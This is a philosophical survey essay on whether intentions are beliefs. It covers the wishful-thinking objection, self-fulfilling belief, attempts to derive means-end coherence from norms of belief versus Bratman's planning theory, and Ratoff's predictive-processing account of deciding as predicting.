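This account has more difficulty explaining why the belief moves anyone. Marušić and Schwenkler borrow Velleman's distinction between accepting something so as to reflect the truth and accepting it so as to create the truth. An intention, they argue, is a commitment to make something true because it appears worth making true. An opponent will reply that intending just is being committed to making something true, so the phrase names the motivation without explaining it. Marušić and Schwenkler could add that practical reasoning starts from things the agent desires, and that these desires move her. But then the belief may again only register her motivation, as a speedometer registers speed,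 without contributing to it.

Clark describes a woman who decides to end a love affair but was never really going to. On his view, her belief that she would end it came from practical reasoning, but the motivation was missing. Schwenkler's later position is that, in the central case, a belief grounded in practical reasoning makes it the case that one is going to act, so believing, intending and being about to act are the same thing. On this position, something has presumably gone wrong in the woman's case. Intention and belief remain identical, but the account describes what happens when a belief does move someone and doesn't explain why hers doesn't.

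### Is deciding a kind of wishful thinking?

Beliefs also need support, and the reasons that support an intention seem to be the wrong kind to support a belief. Donald Davidson thought the strongest argument against identifying intentions with beliefs was that reasons for intending to do something are generally quite different from reasons for believing one will do it. Ana's reason for intending to shop is that her cupboards are nearly empty, while a neighbour's reason for believing she will shop might be that she usually does on Wednesdays.

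Both sides accept this difference, but Hieronymi thinks it distinguishes deciding from predicting, while Marušić and Schwenkler think it distinguishes two kinds of belief. So Davidson's observation refutes their view only if nothing but evidence can support a belief, and they deny that.

Paul Grice's version of the worry is more damaging, because it makes deciding look irrational if cognitivism is right. As Russell explains, just before someone forms an intention, she lacks sufficient evidence that she will act. It is normally rational to form the intention anyway, because she wants to do the thing more than anything else, but it is normally irrational to believe something without sufficient evidence because one wants it to be true. Someone who comes to believe this way that she will win the lottery is thinking wishfully. If an intention is a belief, Ana does the same whenever she makes up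 her mind, and decision becomes what Grice calls "a case of licensed wishful thinking".

Grice and Sarah Paul avoid the problem because they think we infer the belief from an intention that is not itself a belief. Cognitivists need another justification for the belief. They can fairly argue that not every belief needs prior evidence, since people often know what they believe without observing themselves or inferring it. But it is difficult to show that people's beliefs about what they are going to do are similarly exempt.

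Setiya argues that know-how exempts a belief about what one will do from the need for prior evidence. Someone who knows how to bake bread may form the belief that she will bake some, because her know-how supports it. Someone who doesn't know how to bake should intend only to try, or to learn.

Russell, who draws on Paul's criticism of Setiya, raises two problems for this. First, it seems rational for a bride to intend to dance the tango at her wedding before she knows how, and the intention may be what gets her to take lessons. Setiya could perhaps answer that she knows how to learn. The second problem is more serious. Suppose a baker has flour for either a loaf or a cake and knows how to make both. Her know-how gives her no more reason to believe she will make one than the other. If she chooses the loaf, it is because she wants it more. So on the cognitivist's account, her desire determines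 which belief she forms, which is what Grice found objectionable.

Hieronymi suggests a broader licence, modelled on an idea of Tyler Burge's. On this view, people have a default entitlement to rely on their own agency, so until something shows them wrong, they can go directly from reasons for acting to a view of the future in which they act. This covers the bride as well as the baker. But it would entitle the baker to either view of her future. An anti-cognitivist can also accept it, since Hieronymi does not claim that a decision is an ordinary belief.

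### Believing ahead of the evidence

Velleman replies to Grice that the evidence need not come before the belief. On his view, a person may form a belief if she knows that, once she has formed it, it will be true and she will have sufficient evidence for it. Ana's conclusion that she will go shopping will cause her to go, and her knowledge of this is good evidence that she will. The lottery player has no such evidence that she will win, because believing it does not affect the draw.

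Langton compares intentions of this kind with faith, using an example from William James. A climber in the Alps can escape only by a terrible leap, and he has no evidence that he can make it. If he is confident, his confidence will steady his feet and he will succeed, but if he doubts himself, he will hesitate, weaken and fall, so whichever he believes will turn out to be true.

According to Russell, Langton's criticism shows that Velleman has exchanged one form of irrationality for another. Before the climber forms his belief, it is neither true nor justified, so forming it violates the norms of belief. The 1992 reviewer similarly objects that even if the belief is justified as soon as it exists, the climber had to form it before it was justified. The reviewer also argues that such a belief cannot be true, because a true belief must conform to what is already the case. This can't be right,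 because someone who believes that she has at least one belief makes that belief true by holding it.

The complaint about timing is harder to assess. If we require evidence in order to protect people from error, someone who can see that her belief will be true and well supported already seems protected. Langton leaves some room for this in notes about a man who believes in God because he wrongly thinks that his belief will make itself true. He is irrational if a rational belief must be reliably connected to the truth, but he may be rational if only what goes on in his mind matters, since his way of forming beliefs can be seen as aiming at the truth. Ana has a better case, since she is usually right that she will do what she decides to do.

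Marušić and Schwenkler deny that intentions are leaps of faith like the climber's. On their account, an intention is supported by the worth of the action, never by the usefulness of believing that one will perform it. The climber has an excellent reason to jump, but only the benefits of being confident support his confidence that he will land safely. Ana, by contrast, bases her conclusion that she will go shopping on the advantages of shopping.

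### When several beliefs would each come true

On Velleman's account, a diner who wonders what she will have for lunch may believe whatever she likes because, he writes, "you'll have whatever you say". *Epistemic freedom* (1989) defines this as the freedom to affirm any one of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong. Velleman argues that people feel free because they mistake this freedom for the power to escape earlier causes, though they can have it even if those causes determine everything they do.

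Suppose the menu offers soup, salad and pie. Whichever she believes she will have, her belief will be true and she will then have evidence for it. Truth and evidence therefore allow any of the three beliefs without favouring one. If she settles on pie because she would enjoy it most, she believes that she will have pie because she would like that to be true. Velleman can say that this is harmless, since she runs no risk of error. But he also holds that practical reasoning is a kind of theoretical reasoning, and here an ordinary preference about lunch has decided what she believes. He might reply that ordering her favourite dish makes the most sense to her, so her wish to understand herself still favours pie.

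Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, accepts that whenever believing something will make it true, people ought to believe whatever would be best if true, even though this looks like wishful thinking.

Holton presents Langton's worries with the example of a box containing a card that has whatever colour you believe it to have. You will be right whichever colour you settle on, yet it seems very hard to form any belief about the card's colour. A prize for a red card would give you a reason to want it to be red, but wouldn't obviously make the belief easier to form. The diner has no such trouble, so a self-fulfilling belief, even together with a wish that it be true, doesn't explain what she does so easily. The obvious difference is that she gets her pie by ordering it, while the card simply takes on a colour. This favours Setiya or Marušić and Schwenkler, who connect the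 exemption from evidence with action, over Velleman, who connects it with self-fulfilment. It also fits the anti-cognitivist view that the diner finds it easy because she is deciding what to eat, and comes to believe that she will eat the pie only as a result.

Choices between equals are harder still for cognitivists. Bratman argued against Davidson that people can choose even when they know that neither option is best. Suppose Ana finds two identical tins of soup on the shelf. She can reasonably settle on the left one, although nothing in her evidence, her wish to understand herself or the merits of the soup favours it over the right one. But it would be unreasonable for her to become convinced that a fair coin would land heads on grounds that supported tails equally well. A cognitivist can still call her state a belief that she will take the left tin, but she can reasonably form this belief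 when her grounds are perfectly balanced, and can reasonably switch to the opposite one before she reaches out, without having learned anything new.

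## Does the rule that we must intend the means come from belief or from planning?

A man intends to travel to New York today. He believes that he will get there only if he intends to buy a plane ticket, but he doesn't intend to buy one. Cognitivists trace his mistake to his beliefs, while Bratman traces it to his plans. The example comes from Brunero, who gives a formal statement of the rule that the man breaks, means-end coherence. Let I(X) mean that a person intends to X, and B(P) that she believes P. For an end E and a means M, rationality requires that:

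if I(E) and B(E only if I(M)), then I(M)

The traveller can stop breaking this rule by deciding to buy a ticket, giving up the trip, or ceasing to believe that he needs a ticket, perhaps because a friend offers to drive him. All three satisfy the rule equally well. Philosophers call it a wide-scope requirement because it applies to the whole combination of attitudes. Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, states it as a requirement either to intend the means or not to intend the end. On a narrow-scope version, anyone who intended the end would have to intend the means, however foolish the end was.

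The rule refers to *intending* M because some things necessary for an end are only side effects of pursuing it. A teacher who intends to grade fairly may believe that she will do so only if she hurts some students' feelings, but she need not intend to hurt them. If she believes that she will grade fairly only if she intends to hide the names on the papers, she must intend to hide them or give up either that belief or her intention to grade fairly.

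Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, explains why the wide-scope version is better. Suppose a man decides at midnight, against his better judgement, to get a bottle of rum, and tracks down the one shop in town that will sell him one. If he had stayed at home, still determined to have the rum and knowing that he had to go out for it, he would have been incoherent. But his decision gives him no reason to go to the shop, since he himself thinks he would do better to forget about the rum. If intending an end gave people a reason to take the means, they could create reasons for foolish actions just by deciding on foolish ends. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, calls this the "bootstrapping" objection. Sobel, in *Instrumental Rationality*, observes that if adopting an end automatically gave people a reason to pursue it, in a sense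 their deliberation could never reach the wrong answer.

Wallace also points out that the rule doesn't apply to desires. A person can want something very much and do nothing to get it without being irrational. So whatever explains the rule must be something that intending adds to wanting, and cognitivists think it is a belief.

### Deriving the rule from belief

According to weak cognitivism, the traveller believes that he will go to New York, because he intends to. He therefore has two relevant beliefs:

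1. I will go to New York today.
2. I will go to New York today only if I intend to buy a ticket.

Brunero then applies a rule for belief called closure. If someone believes P, and believes that if P then Q, rationality requires her to believe Q or give up one of the other two beliefs. So unless the traveller gives up one of his beliefs, he must also believe:

3. I intend to buy a ticket.

If he stops believing that he will go, he no longer intends to go, since the intention entails the belief. If he stops believing that going depends on intending to buy a ticket, he no longer sees the means as necessary. In either case, he no longer breaks either the practical rule or the rule for belief.

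The remaining option doesn't quite work, because people can believe that they intend something without intending it. The traveller may have spent so long comparing fares that he thinks he has decided to buy a ticket when he hasn't. His beliefs then satisfy closure, but he doesn't intend the means. To complete the derivation, a cognitivist has to show that the rules for belief also exclude this mistake.

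Setiya tried to close this gap in 2007. His approach requires showing that false beliefs about one's own intentions are, in this context, irrational by the standards of belief. Bratman replied that the gap remains. Millgram summarises Bratman's answer in a review of his 2018 book, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*. People sometimes misread their own intentions, and then their beliefs can be consistent even though what they are set to do makes no sense. We still regard them as irrational. Bratman has the stronger case unless Setiya can find something special about these mistakes, because false beliefs are not generally irrational, and being wrong about one's own mind looks more like ignorance than inconsistency.

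Brunero suggests that cognitivists might do better to accept the result. The traveller wouldn't be incoherent for not intending to buy a ticket if he didn't know he needed one, so perhaps he isn't incoherent if he doesn't know that he hasn't decided to buy one. Trusting one's future decisions can also excuse not intending the means. Someone who intends to buy a house next year, and trusts that she will later decide to fill out the paperwork, isn't irrational for not intending to do it yet. But her plan can succeed if she simply makes that decision later, whereas the traveller will still be at home tonight unless he discovers his mistake.

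Strong cognitivists, who hold that an intention is a belief about what one will do, could try an easier way to close the gap. They could replace the third line with "I will buy a ticket" and say that believing this is intending to buy one. But a traveller who merely infers that he will buy a ticket, from the fact that he is going to New York, has made a forecast without forming an intention, and he might never get round to buying it.

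In his 2009 defence of cognitivism, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jacob Ross agrees with Velleman that practical reasoning is a kind of theoretical reasoning. He too derives means-end coherence from the rules for the beliefs that intentions involve. He also argues that cognitivism explains why intentions and beliefs must be consistent without exception. If consistency were only a useful practical rule, we might expect exceptions when someone could gain from conflicting intentions. But such gains don't make inconsistent beliefs rational. This argument depends on people believing that they will do what they intend, so Ross, like Setiya, needs weak cognitivism to be true.

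### The log-lifter's knees

Brunero argues that the usual defences of weak cognitivism make it useless for explaining means-end coherence. He returns to the man who intends to lift a heavy log off his porch but isn't sure he can. Suppose the man believes he will lift it only if he intends to bend his knees, but doesn't intend to bend them. He seems to be making the same mistake as the traveller.

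Harman would say that the man intends only to try. But the man can try without bending his knees. He may remember trying last time with his legs straight and failing. If he intends only to try, then bending his knees isn't a necessary means to anything he intends. Harman's reply therefore saves weak cognitivism, but it wrongly implies that the man can ignore his knees without being incoherent.

Brunero makes the same argument about the forgetful cyclist, who needs to turn left on Bookstore Lane. The argument is less convincing here, because a cyclist who forgets to turn arguably hasn't tried to stop at the bookstore. Brunero answers that people can fail through forgetfulness at something they were trying to do, such as remembering an anniversary. The log-lifter example avoids this complication.

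Velleman's distinction between plans and goals doesn't help either, because the rule applies to goals as well. A man whose goal is to lift the log is incoherent if he thinks he must intend to bend his knees to do it but doesn't intend to bend them. So either weak cognitivism is false, or it is true only of some intentions and cannot explain why the rule applies to the others.

Marušić and Schwenkler's account of conditional intentions allows another reply. Perhaps the man intends to lift the log if it isn't too heavy, and believes he will lift it on that condition. Together with his belief about his knees, this implies that if the log isn't too heavy, he intends to bend them. But he has to bend his knees before he finds out how heavy the log is, so he needs an unconditional intention to bend them, and the derivation requires only a conditional belief.

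A cognitivist could instead deny that the rule applies to people who doubt that they will succeed. Velleman imagines that he intends to fly to Chicago on Tuesday but knows that he often forgets trips. He asks why he should have to buy a ticket he may well waste. Brunero replies that Velleman doesn't have to, because he can give up the trip. The wide-scope rule only forbids him from intending to go and believing that he must intend to buy a ticket while not intending to buy one. If a ticket costs more than the trip is worth, even a traveller who is certain that he will go can reasonably change his mind.

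### Believing only that the end is possible

Wallace's version of cognitivism avoids the trouble over the log by requiring a weaker belief. On his view, a person who intends to do something must believe that it is possible for her to do it. The log-lifter satisfies this condition, since he thinks that he may succeed. Wallace then argues that anyone who is incoherent, and is aware of what she does and doesn't intend, will have three beliefs that cannot all be true. The traveller's would be:

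- It is possible for me to go to New York.
- It is possible for me to go only if I intend to buy a ticket.
- I do not intend to buy a ticket.

Brunero doubts that intending requires even this much belief. Someone can intend to go shopping this evening without knowing whether the only mall in town is open. She doesn't think going shopping is impossible, but she doesn't yet believe it is possible either.

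He also thinks that Wallace misdescribes the traveller's belief about the ticket. Let N stand for the traveller's going to New York, T for his intending to buy a ticket, and ◇ for "it is possible that". Wallace represents the three beliefs as:

◇N, ◇N → T, ¬T

These are inconsistent. But the fact that the traveller hasn't decided to buy a ticket doesn't make the trip impossible, since he could still decide to. What is impossible is going without intending to buy one, so his beliefs should be:

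◇N, ¬◇(N ∧ ¬T), ¬T

These can all be true. In Brunero's comparison, a man who is staying out of Tennessee could still go to Nashville, although he would have to enter Tennessee to get there.

Brunero constructs what he considers the best version of cognitivism. It requires only that a person who intends to do something does not believe she certainly won't do it. The traveller knows that he doesn't intend to buy a ticket, and believes that he certainly won't go unless he intends to buy one. By closure, unless he revises one of these beliefs, he must conclude that he certainly won't go, and so can no longer intend to go.

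Even this modest requirement is controversial. Anscombe described a man hanging from a ledge who intends to hold on although he is as certain as he can be that he will fall. Brunero thinks the man intends to hold on for as long as he can, which he believes he will do. Participants in Buckwalter and colleagues' experiments accepted that people can intend what they believe to be impossible, which also conflicts with the requirement. Brunero defends the requirement by arguing that intentions guide choices. An author who intends to write a paper borrows the library books that will help and leaves the others. If she were certain that she would never write it, no book would seem more useful for writing it than any other, so her intention could not guide her choice.

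### Giving up the end or taking the means

Even if this last version is right, and everyone who breaks the practical rule also breaks a rule for belief, it does not follow that the practical rule exists because of the rule for belief. Brunero gives two reasons to doubt that it does.

One objection is that cognitivism doesn't explain closely related rules. One such rule is that people shouldn't intend to do something and also intend not to do it. Wallace's version can't explain what is wrong with intending both, because someone can consistently believe that it is possible to go and possible not to go. Robert Audi proposed that intending requires believing that success is more likely than not. This explains why those two intentions conflict, but it fails for larger sets of intentions. Brunero imagines a farmer who grows five kinds of fruit and each day picks four of them at random to bring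 to market. A customer who knows this has an 80 per cent chance of finding any given kind. She can consistently believe of each fruit that she will probably buy it, but it would be irrational for her to intend to buy all five.

People also seem irrational when they believe that they ought to do something but don't intend to do it. Brunero knew of no cognitivist explanation of this. The derivation also doesn't cover means that are helpful but not necessary, although most practical reasoning is about such means. Millgram notes that there is rarely exactly one way to reach an end. People who find a drawback in one means usually look for another without giving up the end, and closure has nothing to do with how they choose. A theory that explained all these rules together would be better than one that explained only means-end coherence.

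Brunero's other reason is more serious. When a person's beliefs conflict, she should decide which to change by looking at the evidence. Introspection gives the traveller strong evidence that he doesn't intend to buy a ticket, and he has no evidence that he does. If he still believes that he can't go without intending to buy one, he should conclude that he isn't going. So by the standards of belief, people who notice that they don't yet intend the means should nearly always give up the end.

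Coherent people don't behave that way. When Ana realises on Tuesday that she will get to the shop only if she intends to arrange a lift, and that she doesn't yet intend to, she can phone a friend. She doesn't have to infer from her own state of mind that she won't get there. Whether she should phone depends on how much trouble it is and how badly she needs food, which are reasons for action and not evidence about what she will do.

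A cognitivist could answer that Ana controls this evidence, because as soon as she decides to arrange a lift, she will have evidence that she intends to. That is true, but she would satisfy closure equally well by giving up the trip, and her evidence gives her no reason to change the facts instead of accepting them. Marušić and Schwenkler can say that beliefs about one's own actions may rest on practical reasons, which would explain why she is free to phone. But then the ordinary rules of evidence no longer explain means-end coherence, and deriving it from belief was attractive because those rules were already familiar.

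### Intentions as parts of plans

John Broome suggested a way to use the logic of belief without assuming that intention involves belief. As Wallace explains, Broome regards an intention as an attitude of being set to make something true. If Ana is set to make it true that she goes shopping, and believes this can be true only if she arranges a lift, she defeats her own purpose unless she is also set to make it true that she arranges one.

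Wallace objects that this covers too much. To get to his eleven o'clock class on time, he has to leave by half past ten and drive over the acorns that litter the street. He needs to intend to leave, but he doesn't need to intend to crush the acorns. Broome replies by distinguishing means from consequences. That distinction seems right, but it isn't part of logic, since leaving and crushing acorns are both necessary for arriving on time. Leaving is different because Wallace has to arrange it, while the acorns will be crushed whether or not he thinks about them.

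Bratman's theory begins with this need to arrange things. He regards intentions as parts of plans, and plans as a way for people with limited time and attention to manage their lives. In Millgram's example, Timna plans to spend the next couple of hours studying for an exam, so she doesn't have to keep considering whether to see a film, go to the gym or work a shift at her old restaurant. She can reconsider if something important comes up, but she would get little done if she did so constantly.

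Plans are usually partial. When Ana decides on Monday to go shopping on Wednesday, she leaves open how she will get there and what she will buy. This lets her settle the day now and work out the rest when she knows more. But she won't get to the shop if she never fills in the steps, so at some point she must either decide how to travel or drop the plan. Her plans also have to be compatible with one another and with what she believes about the world, or she won't be able to carry them all out. Brunero reports that Bratman also suggests that intentions aim at coordinated control of action that achieves what the person intends, somewhat as beliefs aim at truth.

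This account handles the cases that cause trouble for cognitivism. The log-lifter should intend to bend his knees because he plans to lift the log, however much he doubts he will succeed. The customer at the fruit market shouldn't intend to buy all five fruits because she cannot carry out that plan. Ana may phone her friend or give up the trip, because either choice leaves her with plans she can carry out. The account also explains why desires, unlike intentions, can conflict harmlessly, since nobody has to act on everything she wants.

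According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the weakness of Bratman's theory is that it may not explain how intentions relate to intentional action in general. People do many things for reasons without seeming to need a plan, and the theory doesn't show why an intention must be present whenever they act for a reason. One response is to accept that some intentional actions involve no intention. Cognitivists who follow Anscombe can instead say that acting for a reason always involves a belief about what one is doing and why.

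### Why follow a useful rule when it isn't useful?

Bratman came to think that the benefits of planning weren't enough to explain the rules. Millgram compares his difficulty to an objection to rule-utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules with the best overall results. If a policy of never lying has the best results, but a particular lie would clearly do good, it is hard to see why someone who cares about results should stick to the policy. Similarly, Timna may do well in general by not reconsidering her plans, but if she would do better to reconsider this afternoon, keeping to her plan looks like following it for its own sake. Even if people generally do better when their intentions are coherent, it doesn't follow that incoherent intentions are always irrational.

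In his later work, Bratman appeals to self-governance, by which he means directing one's own life, both in the moment and over time. He argues that planning is central to how people govern themselves and that they care about doing so. A person therefore has a reason to keep her plans coherent on each occasion, apart from whatever the plan will achieve. Millgram notes that this resembles Velleman's appeal to an ever-present desire to know what one is doing. Bratman had criticised Velleman's account, but he too relies on a concern that is supposed to be present whenever a planner acts.

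Millgram doubts that people care about self-governance as much as Bratman needs them to. Many enjoy novels and films about people swept away by passion or events, and many take jobs that leave them subject to an employer's whims. With mobile phones, people rearrange their days almost minute by minute. Bratman sometimes limits his argument to people who do value self-governance, but a battalion commander who is only following orders has to plan coherently too. If he fails, he seems to make the same mistake as someone who runs her own life, yet Bratman's explanation would apply only to her.

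The argument may also be circular. If people should plan coherently because doing so is a means to governing themselves, the argument assumes that they should take the means to their ends. Millgram therefore prefers to read Bratman as making a claim about what it takes to have a position on a practical question at all. If Ana is determined to go shopping, knows that she must arrange a lift and refuses to arrange one, there may be no answer to whether she is for or against going. On this reading, coherence isn't a means to self-governance, and the commander needs it as much as Ana does. But Ana could admit that she has no definite position on the trip and ask why this is worse than being undecided, which is often rational.

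### Is there any such rule?

Joseph Raz argued in 2005 that instrumental rationality is a "myth", and the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes a similar view to Niko Kolodny. On this view, people have reasons to act, but no separate requirement to make their intentions cohere. If the trip to New York is worth taking, the reasons for taking it are also reasons to buy a ticket, and a traveller who doesn't buy one is ignoring those reasons. If the trip isn't worth taking, he is right not to buy a ticket, and his mistake is still intending to go. Either way, we can describe his mistake without mentioning incoherence. If this view is right, cognitivists and Bratman are trying to explain a rule that doesn't exist.

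This conclusion also affects a wider debate about whether all reasons depend on desires. *Against All Reason* describes how some philosophers use the rule about means and ends to argue that at least one norm doesn't depend on desires. It replies that the rule is a real norm only if it is reasonable to expect people to follow it and possible for them to violate it, and that no interpretation meets both conditions. An interpretation would fail the second condition, for example, if it implied that a man who refuses to buy a ticket never really intended to go, because then nobody could intend an end while refusing the means.

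Raz and Kolodny's view has most difficulty when several ends are equally good. Suppose the traveller had equally strong reasons to visit New York and San Francisco, and chose New York. His reasons for visiting San Francisco haven't changed, so if reasons for means come directly from reasons for ends, he has as much reason as before to buy a ticket to San Francisco. But it would be bizarre to buy that ticket while still intending to spend the day in New York. White argues that accounts of this kind have unacceptable implications when people have more than one permissible option. He adds that saying the intention itself creates a reason would bring back the bootstrapping objection. He also rejects the idea that the intention matters as a prediction of what the person will do.

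The man who wants rum is another difficult case. If he remains determined to have it but never leaves the house, Raz and Kolodny can say that he was wrong to want it and right to stay at home. Yet he also seems to be failing by his own standards, and he would still be failing if he had been right about the rum. Sylvan's position in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* allows for this. Sylvan argues that we can do without instrumental rationality, but that practical rationality still has a structure of its own. Sylvan rejects both Kolodny's attempt to reduce that structure to the reasons people take themselves to have and the attempts by Setiya and Wallace to reduce it to the rules for belief.

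## Can all deciding be a form of predicting what one will do?

According to Ratoff's radical cognitivism, people who seem to be weighing up what to do are predicting what they will do from evidence alone, including their reasons for acting. Velleman's theory is similar, but it does not reduce desires to beliefs. Ratoff is drawn to radical cognitivism partly because it seems to follow from predictive processing, a theory of the brain.

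### From lunch to muscles

Suppose Tom decides to have a burrito for lunch. In the first version of Ratoff's theory, this means he has predicted that he will eat one. He then reasons backwards, as if he had already seen himself eating it and wanted to explain it. The most likely cause is that he walks to the food truck, buys a burrito and bites into it, so he predicts that he will do those things. The most likely cause of his walking is that his muscles contract in a certain order. By this point his reasoning is unconscious, and it ends in a prediction about how his muscles are about to contract. That prediction makes them contract, and he starts walking.

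Every step but the last is an inference to a cause, like concluding from wet streets that it has rained. Ratoff compares these inferences with perception, which cognitive scientists commonly describe as inferring what in the world is causing one's sensory input. For the last step, Ratoff simply posits that predictions of this kind move muscles. Every theory needs some state that sets the body moving, so this is less of a cheat than it may seem. Others call that state a motor command, and Ratoff holds that the motor command is a prediction.

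Tom's prediction also has to lead him to plan. Suppose he believes that he will have a burrito, and that he will have one only if he starts planning now how to get it. He can either drop one of these beliefs or start planning. Ratoff argues that if Tom has good reason to keep both beliefs, starting to plan disturbs his other beliefs least, so the norms of belief require him to do so.

This argument has much the same gap as the attempt to derive means-end coherence from belief, because Tom could believe that he is starting to plan without doing so. Ratoff can reply that planning, on this theory, is only more inference, and that people tend to draw conclusions from what they believe. But people don't draw most of the conclusions they could, and it is hard to see which norm of belief would require Tom to work out what will cause him to have lunch.

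### Where ends come from

Ratoff also has to explain why Tom predicts that he will eat rather than fast, and he appeals to Tom's past experience. Over a lifetime, Tom has seen himself and other people pursue certain outcomes, such as their own well-being, for no further purpose. When he considers what he could bring about next, this experience is evidence that he will pursue an outcome of that sort. In believing that he will, he adopts it as an end. Ratoff locates the "spring of action" in the disposition to generalise from experience, whereas a Humean would locate it in desire.

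This makes it sound as if Tom eats lunch because he always has. Another of Ratoff's examples makes the idea less strange. A man might base a prediction that he will retire on the fact that people like him usually do, or on the fact that retirement brings leisure and he tends to do things that bring him leisure. The second prediction is based partly on what is good about retiring, as a decision would be. Similarly, the taste of a burrito can count in favour of Tom's eating one, because he tends to eat what tastes good.

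Not everything that makes an action likely is a reason to do it. A guest who knows from experience that he will offend his host has no reason to offend him, and Ratoff agrees that it would be absurd to say otherwise. Evidence counts as a reason only if it indicates that being aware of it will lead a person to pursue something as an end or do something as a means to an end.

Ratoff thinks the theory can show that we have some reasons to be prudent and moral whatever we desire, since people have a record of looking after themselves and each other. But these reasons would depend on a person's history instead of their desires. A man who has always been selfish, and has known only selfish people, has little evidence that he will help anyone for their own sake, so on this view he has little reason to do so.

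It is also unclear how the record of past behavior begins. A child's first action can't rest on evidence of what she has done before, and a newborn has seen little of what other people do. Ratoff could say that babies begin with reflexes and act intentionally only once they have seen what they tend to do. But then something other than prediction, and rather like desire, determined which ends the record contains.

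### The scientist, the actor and the pigs

Ratoff's first version of the theory, on which predicting a muscle contraction is enough to cause it, faces a counterexample. An evil scientist has been making a man's arm twitch by stimulating its muscles. The man sees that the scientist is about to do it again and predicts that his muscles will contract. The theory implies that this prediction moves his arm, and so that he moves it intentionally, when in fact he only expects the twitch.

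Ratoff therefore turns to reflective predictions. Only a prediction like "my muscles are about to contract because of this very prediction" can now make a person's muscles contract. Tom predicts that his muscles will contract, thinks the most likely cause is his own prediction, and so infers the reflective prediction. The scientist's victim thinks the most likely cause is the scientist, so he never infers it.

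The pessimistic actor, who expects to fluff his lines because he expects to, shows that a reflective prediction can still fall short of an intention. Ratoff's diagnosis is that the actor's belief puts him under no pressure to plan. He thinks that expecting to stumble will make him stumble without his having to work out how, whereas Tom has to work out how to get his burrito. Ratoff builds this difference into the content of the belief. In the three versions of the theory, Tom's intention is the belief that:

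1. I will eat a burrito.
2. I will eat a burrito because of this very belief.
3. I will intentionally eat a burrito because this very belief puts me under rational pressure to do so.

Ratoff calls the final version a "rationally reflective prediction". The rational pressure includes pressure to plan. Motor commands need only be reflective, since nobody plans how to contract a muscle. The word "intentionally" need not make the definition circular, because Ratoff defines an intentional action as one that results from planning and goes as planned, and planning as inferring the causes of a predicted action.

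To defend the longer content, Ratoff asks when an intention has succeeded. Suppose a man intends to kill someone by shooting him. He misses, but the shot sets off a stampede of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The intention caused the death but didn't succeed, because the man didn't kill his victim as he had planned. Or suppose a woman decides to book flights home for Christmas and then forgets. Her decision has prompted festive thoughts, which lead her to consider the question afresh, decide again and book. Her original decision helped cause the booking, but only the later one succeeded. Ratoff concludes that an intention succeeds only when it works by causing its holder to plan, and that it must represent itself as working that way.

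That is a lot to believe. A three-year-old trying to get a biscuit surely intends to get it, but she probably has no beliefs about rational pressure. Ratoff could say that she has such beliefs but can't put them into words. But the less explicit these beliefs are, the harder they are to distinguish from a tendency to get the biscuit.

The theory does better at separating intention from foresight. Suppose a guest at a party decides to tell a risqué joke to amuse the other guests, knowing that it will offend his prudish host. He would rather not offend the host, but he tells the joke anyway. He believed beforehand both that he would tell it and that it would offend the host. Ratoff can't trace these two beliefs to different kinds of reasoning, as Marušić and Schwenkler would, because according to radical cognitivism both rest on evidence.

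The guest thinks that believing he will tell the joke will cause him to tell it, by leading him to plan how. He doesn't think that believing he will offend the host will cause the offence, since the joke will offend the host whatever he expects. He can therefore go on believing that he will give offence without planning how to. Ratoff thus distinguishes the two cases correctly without mentioning what the guest wants.

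### A prophecy of murder

If an intention is a belief with a certain content, it seems that anyone who can give you grounds for the belief can give you the intention. Ratoff imagines a reliable seer who tells you that you will intentionally kill your father. The seer adds that you will do it because believing the prophecy will put you under rational pressure to do it. If you believe the seer, you seem to have formed the intention to kill your father just because someone said you would.

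Ratoff replies that you cannot rationally believe all of it. You have a lifetime of evidence that you do things only as ends or as means to ends. Nobody kills his father as an end. Ratoff finds only three kinds of end in his own life: his own interests, the good of others and the demands of morality. He allows in a footnote that some people also pursue knowledge or the worship of God for its own sake. You might kill your father as a means, say to avenge a terrible wrong. But then your intention would have to be based on an end you already had and a belief that killing him would serve it, and the seer has given you neither. You can rationally believe only that you will kill him one day because of some belief you have yet to form, which is mere foresight.

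This reply depends on the prophecy being so out of character. Suppose the seer instead says that you will visit a lonely neighbour on Saturday, for the neighbour's sake and because you believe you will. Given how you have acted in the past, you may find that easy to believe. On Ratoff's account, you would then intend to visit before you had considered whether you should. Ratoff might accept this, since a belief that leads you to plan the visit functions as an intention. But it is natural to think that you would still have to decide whether to go.

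The reply also concerns only what people can rationally believe. A credulous man might accept the whole prophecy about his father. His belief would then have the content of an intention. Since it doesn't rest on any further end, it would count under Ratoff's definitions as an intention to kill his father for its own sake. Yet the man might be horrified and beg his friends to lock him up. Ratoff could say that an irrational intention is still an intention, but this man seems to dread what he will do without being settled on doing it.

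### Ties, weak wills and new resolutions

Tom can face a choice like Ana's between two identical tins of soup. If two food trucks are equally near and sell the same burritos, his evidence favours neither, so his reasoning stops and he goes hungry. Ratoff acknowledges this problem in a footnote and leaves the full discussion to another paper, but suggests that real ties may never occur, because something always makes one option look more likely to the person choosing.

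Even if that is true, slightly stronger evidence for one option doesn't help much. If Tom's evidence makes it 51 per cent likely that he will go to the left truck, he should be 51 per cent confident that he will, which falls well short of believing it. But he can simply go left, and it would be silly not to. Velleman would let him believe that he will go left before his evidence supports it, but Ratoff thinks Tom's beliefs should depend on his evidence alone.

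Other philosophers argue from ties between options that the will is separate from judgement. Fix's *Intellectual Isolation* explains their reasoning with two equally good roads through a wood. A traveller can't judge that he should take one over the other, yet he can take one, so he must have some capacity besides judging. They make the same argument from weakness of will, as when someone judges that she should work on her paper but goes dancing instead.

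Ratoff also puts off weakness of will, which looks like the harder problem. If the dancer's reasons are evidence about what she will do, then judging that she has most reason to work roughly amounts to judging that her evidence favours her working. But on Ratoff's theory her intention to dance is a belief that she will dance, so she believes something that she judges her evidence doesn't support. Philosophers disagree about whether people ever do this. *Agency, Akrasia, and the Normative Environment* (2019, abstract on PhilPeople) describes some sceptics who argue from the alleged absence of such beliefs that people do not control what they believe as they control what they do. If such beliefs never occur, Ratoff's theory seems to make weakness of will impossible.

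Ratoff might say that the dancer's reasons are only part of her evidence. Her reasons may favour working, but she predicts that she will dance because she knows she can never resist a good song. However, Ratoff counts any evidence for the belief that makes up an intention as a reason for the intended action. If her past lapses support an intention to dance, they are therefore also a reason to dance, and each new lapse strengthens that reason.

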